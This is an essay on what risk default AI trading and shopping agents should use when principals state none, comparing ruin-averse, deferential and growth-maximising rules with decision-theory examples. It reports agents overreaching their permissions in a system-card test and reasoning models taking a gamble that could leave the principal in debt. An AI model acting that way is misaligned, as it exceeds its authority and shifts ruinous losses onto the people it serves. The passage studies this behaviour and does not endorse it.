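# Whether AI agents should avoid ruin by default when their principals state no risk preference

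## The choice an agent faces when its principal is silent about risk

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel, buying goods or trading shares. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. If someone gives a trading agent $1,000 to invest, that person is the principal and the $1,000 is the agent's bankroll, the resource it has to work with. Most things an agent can do with a bankroll have uncertain results, so it has to choose how much risk to take, and the principal may never have said how much they want. An agent's default is the setting it uses when the principal has given no instruction. People disagree about what the default for risk should be, and much of the disagreement concerns ruin, a loss from which the principal cannot recover because it leaves them unable to continue or choose again.

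### Agents that spend and trade

For ordinary consumers, the question became practical in the second half of 2026. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on September 8, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with agents called Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists selling a car for more and lowering a bill among the jobs Muse can do. Selling a car involves a gamble, because the seller can accept the current offer or wait for a better one that may not come. Dots can make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and on December 2 OpenAI extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Muse also has a default for when to ask permission, which applies to users who never open the settings. Meta says the agent checks with the user before sensitive actions such as purchases, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs.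 Meta Muse* found that the default option prompts for only some actions.

In late September the US brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. More than 150,000 of them had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Customers instruct these agents in plain English. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Another is to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls 2% or more in a day. Neither specifies how much the customer is prepared to lose, and under the second, the agent would keep buying through a long slide until the account ran out of cash. Robinhood warns of the "possible loss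 of your entire investment" and holds the customer responsible for every trade. Much the same seems to apply to shopping agents. A lawyer whom CBS News interviewed for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* said that consumers are liable if an agent they have authorised overspends.

Customers can set limits on their trading agents. Robinhood gives each agent a dedicated account and lets the user cap the size of each trade or require approval for every transaction. PYMNTS reported in *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced per-trade and daily caps in November, along with an "auto-stop" that halts the agent once the portfolio has fallen by a percentage the user chooses. These controls only partly specify the customer's risk preference, because an agent that must stop after a 30% loss still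 has to decide how much risk to take before then.

The stakes vary a good deal from one user to the next. The Information reported in the summer that Robinhood's customers had so far mostly used these accounts to experiment. Someone who loses a small experimental account loses very little, but the same loss would be a disaster for a customer who had put their savings in it. An agent that sees only its own account may not be able to tell which kind of customer it has.

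### What goals and probabilities leave open

An agent can know what its principal wants and how likely each action is to bring it about, and still not know which action to take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with an example. Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a meal at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both know that the mediocre one will take them. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that knew their tastes and the odds perfectly would still need to know their risk attitudes to book for both of them. A risk attitude is the weight someone gives to the worse and better possible results of a choice, beyond their probabilities.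 Kate gives more weight than Nate to ending up with no dinner.

The usual way to combine values and probabilities is expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and the expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A 60% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 6. If the utilities are just amounts of money, this sum ignores how widely the results are spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

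Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and is choosing between two treatments. With the first, the patient is certain to lose 2 years of life. With the second, the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient, who considers only the average, takes the second. Another patient would rather lose 2 years for certain than face a chance of losing 18. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational, and many decision theorists now agree that rationality alone does not require one particular attitude to risk. If they are right, a doctor who chooses for the patient cannot determine the right treatment from the years and probabilities alone.

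There are two common ways to write the cautious patient's attitude down, and they use the word "utility" differently. The first bends the utilities. If losing 18 years counts as more than ten times as bad as losing 2, the first treatment has the higher expected utility, and the caution sits in the shape of the utility function. The second, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed, leaves the values alone and transforms the probabilities. For a gamble with two results, of which the better has probability p, the value is

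u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where r is the person's own risk function. With r(p) = p this is the ordinary average. With r(p) = p², the second treatment comes to −18 + 0.81 × 18, or about −3.4, which is worse than the sure loss of 2. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitudes separate in this way, and so in their usage "maximising expected utility" means being risk-neutral. For gambles over money, economists mostly take the first route. A utility function is then a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred gambles have a higher expected number, and a cautious person can maximise expected utility perfectly well.

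On that first route, a single number, relative risk aversion (γ), often represents the whole attitude to risk. It measures how fast the value of extra wealth falls as wealth grows. The standard family of utility functions is u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for wealth w, or log w when γ = 1. When wealth doubles, the value of one more dollar stays the same at γ = 0, halves at γ = 1 and falls to a quarter at γ = 2.

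The certainty equivalent expresses the same information in money. It is the sure amount that someone values as much as a given gamble. For a coin flip that leaves a person with either 50 or 200, the certainty equivalent is 125 (the average) at γ = 0, 100 at γ = 1, and 80 at γ = 2. If an agent can take a sure 110 instead of the coin flip, it should decline for the person with γ = 0 and accept for the other two, although the odds and sums are the same for all three.

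### A bankroll of 100

Repeated bets make the differences much larger. Suppose a principal gives an agent 100 and asks it to make the money grow. The agent can place ten bets in a row, staking any part of what it holds on each. Each bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it.

Each unit staked on these bets returns 1.2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent stakes its whole bankroll every round. After ten rounds its expected bankroll is 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and the chance of ten wins in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The agent ends with 102,400 in those cases and nothing in the other 99.4%, so the whole average comes from the rare runs of ten wins.

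A Kelly agent, named after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956, stakes 20% of its bankroll each time. At these odds, that fraction maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll. The agent finishes with less than it started with in about 37% of cases, and ten straight losses would leave it with about 11. A strictly ruin-averse agent sets aside part of its bankroll and never stakes it. The size of that part is a further choice; the table assumes that the agent sets aside 50 and applies the 20% rule to the rest.

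| Agent | Average after ten bets | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, stakes everything | 619 | 0 | 0 |
| Kelly, stakes 20% | 148 | 122 | 11 |
| Ruin-averse, locks away 50 and stakes 20% of the rest | 124 | 111 | 55 |

Ranking the agents by average result exactly reverses their ranking by worst case. The first behaves like someone with γ = 0 and the second like someone with γ = 1. The third follows a different kind of rule, because it never bets the 50 it has locked away, however good the odds become. All three know the probabilities, and each can fairly claim to be doing what the principal asked.

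### What silence can mean

A principal who says "make it grow" and stops there may be in one of several situations.

The principal may have no view on risk. Many people have never considered whether they would accept a one-in-three chance of ending up with less than they started with in return for a typical gain of about a fifth. In that case, the agent has no existing preference to discover. If it asks, the person will probably answer, but the answer may depend on how the agent phrased the question.

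The principal may also have a view and not have stated it. Perhaps the money is next month's rent, and the principal thought that too obvious to mention. An agent with access to the principal's email, accounts and past decisions may be able to find this out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests Dots on a related skill. Testers gave the agent a chain of tasks and often changed its permissions during the chain without telling it, so it had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions, context and common sense. Dots committed no severe breaches, but evaluators flagged moderate overreach in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The test concerned permission rather than appetite for risk, which is arguably harder to infer because records tend to show what people did, not how much loss they would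 have accepted.

In the remaining case, the principal has deliberately left the matter to the agent. Even knowing the principal's own attitude to risk perfectly might not tell the agent how much risk to take, because, as Thoma points out, a cautious person may like, or at least tolerate, a more daring representative. What the principal took the agent to be also matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which stand in for their users and should copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly limits so that the tools deliver good results. Someone who thinks they have bought a tool may be silent because they assume the developer has already chosen a sensible attitude to risk.

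These situations can look identical to the agent because the instruction is the same in each. Asking the principal would often help to tell them apart, but questions take up the principal's time, and some of these products are meant to run unsupervised. Robinhood, for example, advertises strategies that run overnight while the customer sleeps. An agent that asks a question overnight still needs some risk setting to use until the customer replies.

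### The competing defaults

Philosophers have already studied a version of this problem in the choices that doctors, relatives and policy-makers make for other people. Thoma sorts their answers into three groups. On a permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On a required view, the chooser must apply one particular attitude, whatever the other person's is. On a deferential view, the chooser must follow the other person's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out. Thoma mainly discusses cases where that attitude is known. When it is unknown, the deferential view offers less guidance, and writers have defended a required attitude mainly for such cases. Buchak, for example, holds that the chooser should then apply the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

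Three positions on how AI agents should treat risk by default follow similar lines. The first and third prescribe a single attitude to risk for every principal who states no preference, while the second is based on deference.

The first view is that an agent should avoid ruin unless its principal says otherwise, because almost everyone fears ruin, even if they differ about smaller risks. With the bankroll of 100, the agent would bet only part of the money.

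The second is that such caution amounts to paternalism, because it overrides or replaces the principal's own choice, for their own good, in a matter that is theirs to decide. The agent should ask what risks this principal wants to run, or work from the best evidence it has about them.

The third is that the agent should maximise the bankroll's long-run growth, because doing so suits most plausible utility functions. It would stake 20% of its current bankroll on each bet, and a principal who wanted a bolder or safer strategy could say so.

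## What counts as ruin and how to write an aversion to it

An agent cannot follow the instruction "avoid ruin" until someone specifies what counts as ruin and how much the agent may give up to avoid it. Suppose a principal who owns £500,000 gives an agent £500 to stake on the ten double-or-nothing bets from the earlier example. If the agent loses the £500, its task is over, but the principal is only 0.1% poorer and can supply another £500 the next day. The same loss could ruin someone who needed the £500 for the month's rent.

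### Whose ruin

An agent that guards its own budget can serve a rich principal badly, even a fairly cautious one. Suppose the owner of the £500,000 has logarithmic utility (γ = 1) over their total wealth. An agent that treats the £500 as all the money there is will stake 20% of it on each bet, which is worth as much to this principal as a sure profit of about £240. An agent that stakes everything on every bet will lose the £500 in 99.4% of cases and otherwise finish with £512,000. The principal should value this second strategy as much as a sure profit of about £1,640, because losing £500 hardly affects them, although it would be the worst strategy on offer if the £500 were all they had.

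An agent can also be too willing to risk its budget. The same principal might divide the whole £500,000 among 1,000 agents. The loss of any one £500 budget would still be trivial, but if all the agents run on the same model and buy shares in the same company, they may fail together and leave the principal with nothing.

Some ruinous losses never appear in the account. An agent with access to a firm's files could delete the only copy of the firm's customer records. An agent that handles a consultant's email could send a client's confidential documents to a competitor, and the consultant might not find another client. A rule about the bankroll wouldn't prevent either loss, and it could make the first more likely if the agent cancels a backup service to save money.

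Ruin aversion is an unwillingness to risk ruin that is stronger than the unwillingness to risk ordinary losses. Once ruin is defined, there are several ways to write this aversion. The agent can have a utility function that falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. It can also give avoiding ruin absolute priority over its other aims, cap the probability of ruin, or set aside part of its bankroll and never bet it.

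### Utility that falls without limit

With logarithmic utility, every halving of the bankroll lowers utility by the same amount, however small the bankroll already is. Utility therefore falls towards minus infinity as the bankroll approaches zero. A gamble with any chance of leaving the agent with exactly nothing has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent with the bankroll of 100 will never stake all of it on a bet it could lose.

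The same holds for every γ above 1, but not for values below 1. At γ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of wealth and is finite at zero, so an agent offered a single chance to double its whole bankroll or lose it will accept if the chance of winning is above 71%. Ayres and Sandilya (1986) argued more generally, in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, that expected-utility maximisation as usually practised puts an upper limit on what anyone would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and can lead to policies that fail to prevent catastrophes even when prevention would have been fairly cheap.

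A utility function with no lower limit removes that ceiling, but only for outcomes of exactly zero. A principal left with a single penny is effectively ruined, yet the formula gives that outcome a large but finite penalty. An agent with γ = 1 and a bankroll of 100 would accept up to a 7% chance of being left with 0.01 if it otherwise doubled its money. At γ = 2 the limit is about 1 in 20,000. But raising γ also makes the agent more cautious about small and medium losses, so no value of γ suits a principal who hates ruin but is relaxed about everything else.

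Infinite penalties also prevent the agent from comparing dangers. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing between three drugs. Each would cure a fatal disease, but the drugs have a 20%, 1% and 0.000001% chance, respectively, of killing the patient. If death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. A trading agent would have the same trouble choosing a broker. Any broker could collapse and lose the agent's whole bankroll, so the agent would rank a reckless broker equal to a sound one.

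### Absolute priority

Smith avoids this problem by measuring the two kinds of harm on separate scales. Each option gets a list of numbers, and the agent compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. For a trading agent, the first number could be the chance of ruin and the second the expected profit. Such an agent prefers the sound broker to the reckless one, but it also puts avoiding ruin above any amount of profit.

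Preferences of this kind violate continuity, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if maximising expected utility. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability p at which a person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is a bankroll of 101, B is 100 and C is nothing, then some chance of losing everything must be small enough to accept for the sake of 1 more. A risk-neutral agent would accept a chance of up to about 1%, but an agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding ruin would accept no chance at all. (Logarithmic utility also violates continuity when zero is a possible result.) According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman,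 2025), earlier work by Hausner showed that dropping continuity leads to utilities in exactly this dictionary-like form.

Many people think continuity fails when C is death, and would say that no chance of dying is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, although a car might kill them on the way. This shows that most people do not give absolute priority to avoiding death, but, as Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (2021), it doesn't show that doing so would be irrational.

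Stefánsson has a different argument that is harder to answer. Suppose the agent with 100 is willing to run some risk of falling to 99 for a chance of reaching 101, and would exchange any risk of falling to 99 for some smaller risk of falling to 98, any risk of falling to 98 for some smaller risk of falling to 97, and so on. Each exchange seems reasonable for an agent that simply wants more money, but together they commit it to accepting some risk of falling to zero for a gain of 1, which is what it meant to rule out. The agent can avoid this only by drawing a line, perhaps at 50, and refusing every exchange that crosses it. Someone then has to explain why 50 is acceptable and 49 is a catastrophe. That is easy for a debtor who must pay exactly 50 tomorrow, but most principals probably have no such line. Stefánsson also explores a compromise in which a person may accept some risk of catastrophe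 only in return for a large enough improvement.

In the betting example, absolute priority on staying above 50 would do little harm, because the bets are the only danger and the agent could stake only what it held above 50. Outside such examples, almost everything an agent does carries some chance of disaster. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that any action might break a promise the person has forgotten making, so someone who refuses to run any risk of breaking a promise may do nothing at all. Similarly, an agent's purchase might expose the principal's card details to a thief, and an email it sends might start a lawsuit. Doing nothing is risky too, because the bank that holds the cash could fail.

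The agent would then choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider profit only to break exact ties. A commenter on the LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* observed that such ties rarely occur, because one can usually measure the first goal more closely instead of turning to the second. The principal's request would then have almost no influence on what the agent did.

Huemer also considers the opposite setting, in which the priority applies only when the disaster is certain. Hardly anything is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. That leaves a threshold between the two.

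### A cap on the probability of ruin

Investors have long used such thresholds. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) examines a version in which the investor sets a survival level s and a maximum probability α, then picks the portfolio with the highest expected wealth among those whose chance of ending below s is at most α.

With a survival level of 50 and ten bets, an agent that stakes 20% of its bankroll each time has a 5.5% chance of ending below that level. If the agent must stake the same fraction every time, it can stake at most about 14.5% when α is 5%, and almost 22% when α is 6%. A difference of one percentage point, which few principals could justify or even notice, raises the maximum stake by about half. Choosing α has long been difficult. Borch, in *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, quotes Guldberg, who had written about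 the probability of ruin more than fifty years earlier and left its acceptable level to subjective judgement or outside conditions.

A. D. Roy's 1952 safety-first rule minimises the probability of disaster, so the investor doesn't have to choose α. In the version described in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012), the investor names a disaster level and minimises the chance of ending below it, provided that expected final wealth is at least that level. If the disaster level is 50, an agent with 100 can reduce the chance to zero by never betting or by betting only the surplus above 50, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen et al., 2000) describes the same problem in investment, which becomes degenerate if the minimum lies below what a riskless asset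 pays.

A safety-first rule meant to protect a principal from ruin can require an agent to take large risks if the disaster level is above what the agent holds. Say the principal owes 200, and the agent has 100 and one bet left. It has a chance of avoiding disaster only if it stakes everything. Roy's condition on expected wealth rules this out, since the bet leaves only 120 on average, but people often drop that condition. Chiu and colleagues found that without it, the problem either becomes trivial or leads to heavy borrowing in pursuit of a target. Arzac was less troubled by such risk-taking. He argued that someone already below the survival level may do better to gamble than to stay there, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

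Arzac's main objection to a fixed cap on the chance of ruin is that no gain, however large, can make up for exceeding the cap even slightly. Such a cap violates continuity and independence, the axiom that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles should not change which one a person prefers. These violations can affect which portfolio an investor chooses. In one of Arzac's examples, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 35%, 55% and 75% and expected final wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor who maximizes expected wealth under a 60% cap must choose the second. Tossing a coin between the other two would carry the same 55% chance of ruin and give a higher expected wealth, just over 1. An investor who traded expected wealth against the chance of ruin at a constant rate would never choose the second portfolio.

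Arzac instead has the investor subtract a finite penalty whenever final wealth is below the survival level. This satisfies the axioms, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Of the three agents in the earlier table, the one that stakes everything remains best by this measure until the penalty reaches almost 500, or five times the bankroll. Above that, the agent that locks away 50 is best.

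A cap also depends on how many acts it covers, which matters for agents that run for months. If each act carries an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance over 1,000 acts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total for 1,000 acts to 0.1%, the agent would have to limit the chance for each act to about one in a million. Setting that limit requires a rough estimate of how many acts lie ahead, which isn't available for an agent with no end date. A developer could instead give the agent a lifetime allowance of risk and let it use up a little with each act. Once the allowance ran out, the agent would again have to avoid any risk of ruin.

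Huemer shows that thresholds can produce contradictory advice. Suppose an agent with a 1% cap on the risk of ruin is offered two attractive trades, each with a separate 0.9% chance of ruining the principal. The cap allows each trade on its own but forbids the pair, which carries a risk of about 1.8%, so the advice depends on whether the agent treats the trades as one decision or two.

Smith finds a similar problem in how people divide up the dangers. In one example, a person hands over a pill picked at random from 10 million headache pills, ten of which are poisoned, and follows a rule of ignoring any outcome less likely than one in five million. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is one in a million, above the threshold. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in 10 million, and the person may ignore them all. An agent that listed fraud,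 a failed broker and a market crash as separate outcomes could dismiss a serious risk of ruin in the same way.

### A floor under the bankroll

The simplest version limits what the agent may stake. In *Allais Paradox*, Clark quotes the French economist Maurice Allais as saying that prudent people begin by fixing a maximum loss they do not want to exceed. An agent that locks away 50 of its 100 does this. It would still have at least 50 after ten thousand bets, so nobody has to estimate how long it will run. The principal can understand the rule without knowing anything about probability. Coinbase's auto-stop for trading agents is a rough version of it.

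A floor covers only losses from the agent's own bets, so it does not forbid nearly everything, as absolute priority does. The broker holding the locked 50 may still fail. The floor also works only if the agent can be sure how much each bet could lose. A share can close at 60 and open the next morning at 40, too late for an order to sell at 50. An agent that borrows to invest can lose more than it put in.

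Someone still has to set the floor, and the choice makes a large difference. With a floor of 90, and 20% of the surplus on each bet, the agent averages 105 after ten bets and can fall no lower than 91. With a floor of 10, it averages 143 but could fall to 20. A principal who needs £450 of a £500 budget for rent needs a floor of £450, while one with £500,000 may not want a floor at all. The floor may also need to change over time. If the agent turns 100 into 1,000, a floor of 50 protects only 5% of what the principal now has, and the principal may no longer think of 50 as the amount they cannot afford to lose.

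### Agents that stop when the money runs out

An agent can behave as if it feared ruin even when its goal doesn't include that fear. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that try to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of rounds. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It can never lose more than it has left, so if it holds 10 and an outcome would take away 100, it counts a loss of 10 in its own calculation.

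The agent has a reason to keep running because it earns nothing after it stops, but it also has a reason to gamble because someone else bears any loss beyond its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that an agent with a large enough budget ignores both incentives and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with a small budget and many rounds left tends to pick the action most likely to keep it running, even if that action has a lower expected reward. When few rounds are left, it can turn risk-seeking, by which they mean that it considers the possible gains and disregards how bad the losses could be.

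Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 20, or a very detailed answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100. The three options average 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant counts either bad result as a loss of 10, the whole budget. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer.

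The researchers also tried a gambling problem on five language models from 2024 and 2025. The model starts with $1. In each round it can choose a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if it runs out of money. In a ten-round game, all five models chose silver for the first round. In a three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when the prompt let them think as long as they needed. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver, as did the reasoning models when the prompt told them to answer fast. The researchers present these results only as qualitative illustrations, and a handful of runs on older models is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

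Still, the reasoning models had the arithmetic right. If the game wipes out any debt, starting with gold and playing well afterwards leaves $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. But if the principal has to pay what the agent owes, the same plan leaves them in debt 62.5% of the time and with $1.25 on average, whereas choosing silver three times would guarantee them $4.

Penalising the disastrous outcome more heavily does not work. If the detailed answer's bad result meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the assistant with a budget of 10 would still count it as a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the reward for outcomes that the dangerous action cannot produce. In the last round of the assistant example, a reward of more than 9 for asking for detail would be enough to prevent the disaster, but the user would then get a request for more detail,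 worth 1 to them, instead of the moderate answer, worth 7. The method offers no guarantee if every available action could lead to the outcome that the principal wants to avoid.

The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by stopping. In the assistant example, the agent no longer chooses the risky answer once it plans somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. Longer plans take more computation, and they can make an agent with a small budget too cautious, so that it chooses safe actions that earn its principal very little.

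## The argument from a near-universal fear of ruin

The case for making AI agents avoid ruin by default has three steps:

1. Nearly everyone is averse to ruin.
2. An agent with no other evidence about its principal's attitude to risk should act on what nearly everyone wants.
3. So such an agent should avoid ruin unless its principal tells it otherwise.

Surveys and experiments can help test whether almost everyone wants to avoid ruin. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether an agent should act on that preference for a principal who has stated none.

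### How common the fear of ruin is

In experiments with small sums, most people are cautious, though far from all. In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, who review this research, 56–81% of participants switched later than that, depending on the version of the experiment, and 6–15% switched sooner.

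Caution seems to grow with the stakes. In a 1980 study, Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries whose prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were at least somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the prizes grew.

Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents made a series of hypothetical choices between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing, and rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Attitudes varied far more within countries than between them. An agent would therefore learn fairly little about a principal's willingness to take ordinary risks from knowing where they live.

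None of these choices could have ruined anyone. Holt and Laury put typical relative risk aversion (γ) at about 0.3 to 0.5. If that estimate held for stakes of any size, a person with γ = 0.3 would stake everything they owned on a single double-or-nothing bet if the chance of winning was above 62%. Hardly anyone would bet their home and savings on those terms. Either people become much more cautious as the stakes approach everything they have, or they treat ruin as a special kind of loss. Either explanation would support the claim that nearly everyone is averse to ruin, but the support comes more from what people plainly refuse to do than from experiments.

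### Disliking ruin and avoiding it

People who dislike ruin do not always act to avoid it. For example, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 finance and economics students and young finance professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin (*Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 2016). They knew the coin came up heads 60% of the time, the same odds as in the example with the bankroll of 100. They could stake any part of their money on each flip and keep what they had at the end, up to $250.

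Someone who staked 10–20% of their balance on heads each time would have reached the maximum in about 95% of cases, with almost no chance of going broke. But 28% of the participants lost everything, and only 21% reached the maximum. Eighteen people bet their whole balance on a single flip at some point, and 41 bet on tails at least once.

This is weaker evidence against a general fear of ruin than it may seem. The $25 came from the experimenters, so people who lost it all left no poorer than they had arrived. The bets on tails also suggest confusion, because they made no financial sense for anyone who understood the odds. If these people wanted to keep their money but didn't know how much they could safely bet, an agent that limited its bets would have done what they wanted, while one that learned its attitude to risk from their past bets would have repeated their mistakes.

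Buying lottery tickets is usually compatible with fearing ruin, because most buyers spend very little on them. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, notes that people commonly have an "S-shaped" attitude to risk, which makes them favour gambles with a small chance of a very large gain. Someone with this attitude might buy a $2 ticket for a chance at millions and also insure their house, and neither purchase exposes them to ruin. Compulsive gamblers do lose their savings and homes, but many of them want to stop, so their losses are poor evidence that they don't mind ruin.

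Founders accept a high chance that their company will fail, but that failure need not ruin them. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) describes a similar choice between staying in a dull job, with a utility of 4, and joining a start-up. The start-up has a 1% chance of an outcome worth 7, a 29% chance of 6, a 50% chance of 4 and a 20% chance of 1. Its average is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person narrowly prefers it. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values it at 3.1 and keeps the dull job, while someone with r(p) = √p values it at 4.9 and strongly prefers the start-up. Buchak considers a wide range of such attitudes reasonable. These people are not disagreeing about ruin, since the worst outcome is an unpleasant job that barely pays the bills.

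A founder who mortgages the family home to keep a company running is an exception, and someone in so much trouble that only a long shot can get them out may be another. Such people may fear ruin as much as anyone and still choose to risk it.

### From most people to one principal

Even if 95% of principals want their agents to avoid ruin, that doesn't settle what an agent should do for a principal who has stated no risk preference, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One misses 10% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, while the other misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%. Which test is better depends on how bad it is to leave a sick person untreated compared with treating a healthy one. With 95% agreement, a cautious default would do more harm than good only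 if needless caution harmed each of the other 5% more than 19 times as much as unwanted risk would harm each of the majority.

The 95% figure would have to hold for the agent's users, who may differ from the people surveyed. Someone who opens an account to let an AI trade shares overnight is probably more willing to take risks than the average person. General surveys are likely to be a better guide for an agent that books travel or shops.

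A developer who sets a default is choosing for many people at once, and a default that is terrible for most of them can still look good when their results are added together. Suppose a million principals each give an agent 100 for the ten bets, and the agents' results are independent. If every agent stakes everything each time, the principals will together end up with about 619 million, compared with 148 million if every agent stakes 20%. But about 6,000 people will hold all of that 619 million, and the other 994,000 will have nothing.

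Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) gives a reason not to judge a default by the total. In one example, two people each have a welfare level of 5 and can either keep it or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, but if both people have the risk function r(p) = p², each values their own side of it at only 2.75. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out what the gamble is worth to each person before adding anything up. Under that method, the developer could not use the 619 million to defend the reckless default to cautious users.

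### Buchak's cautious default

Buchak defends a cautious default without relying on what most people want. Under her Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. Otherwise they should assume that the person has the most risk-avoidant attitude a reasonable person could have.

To support this, Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance. Learning that most people would risk the heat shouldn't change their minds if a sizeable minority would refuse it. By contrast, someone buying a friend an ice cream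 cone who knows only that most people prefer chocolate can reasonably buy chocolate.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives another example, in which a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to take them without seatbelts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turned out that everyone would rather have gone without seatbelts.

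The same paper gives a rough idea of how cautious this default would be. Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible results about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. She adds that this is far more cautious than most people are. In a coin flip, a five-to-one ratio gives the better result a weight of one sixth. If every unit of money is worth the same, a flip that leaves someone with 50 or 200 is then worth 75, less than the 80 it was worth to someone with γ = 2.

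An agent with this attitude would be very cautious about ordinary risks, but it might not avoid ruin. One risk function that fits Buchak's limit is roughly r(p) = p^2.6. An agent that used it and valued every unit of money equally would refuse a single bet of any size with a 60% chance of doubling the stake. If the chance rose to 80%, it would stake its whole bankroll. To make the agent protect its principal from ruin, a developer would also have to give ruin a very low utility, and Buchak's principle doesn't determine how low.

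Buchak says that the principle matches how people already make decisions for others, but the evidence is mixed. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu that found people more cautious for others than for themselves in some contexts and more daring in others. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) report an experiment in which choosing for another person cost the participants something. The participants were more risk-averse for others on average, but varied a good deal.

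### Why a bad result might matter more

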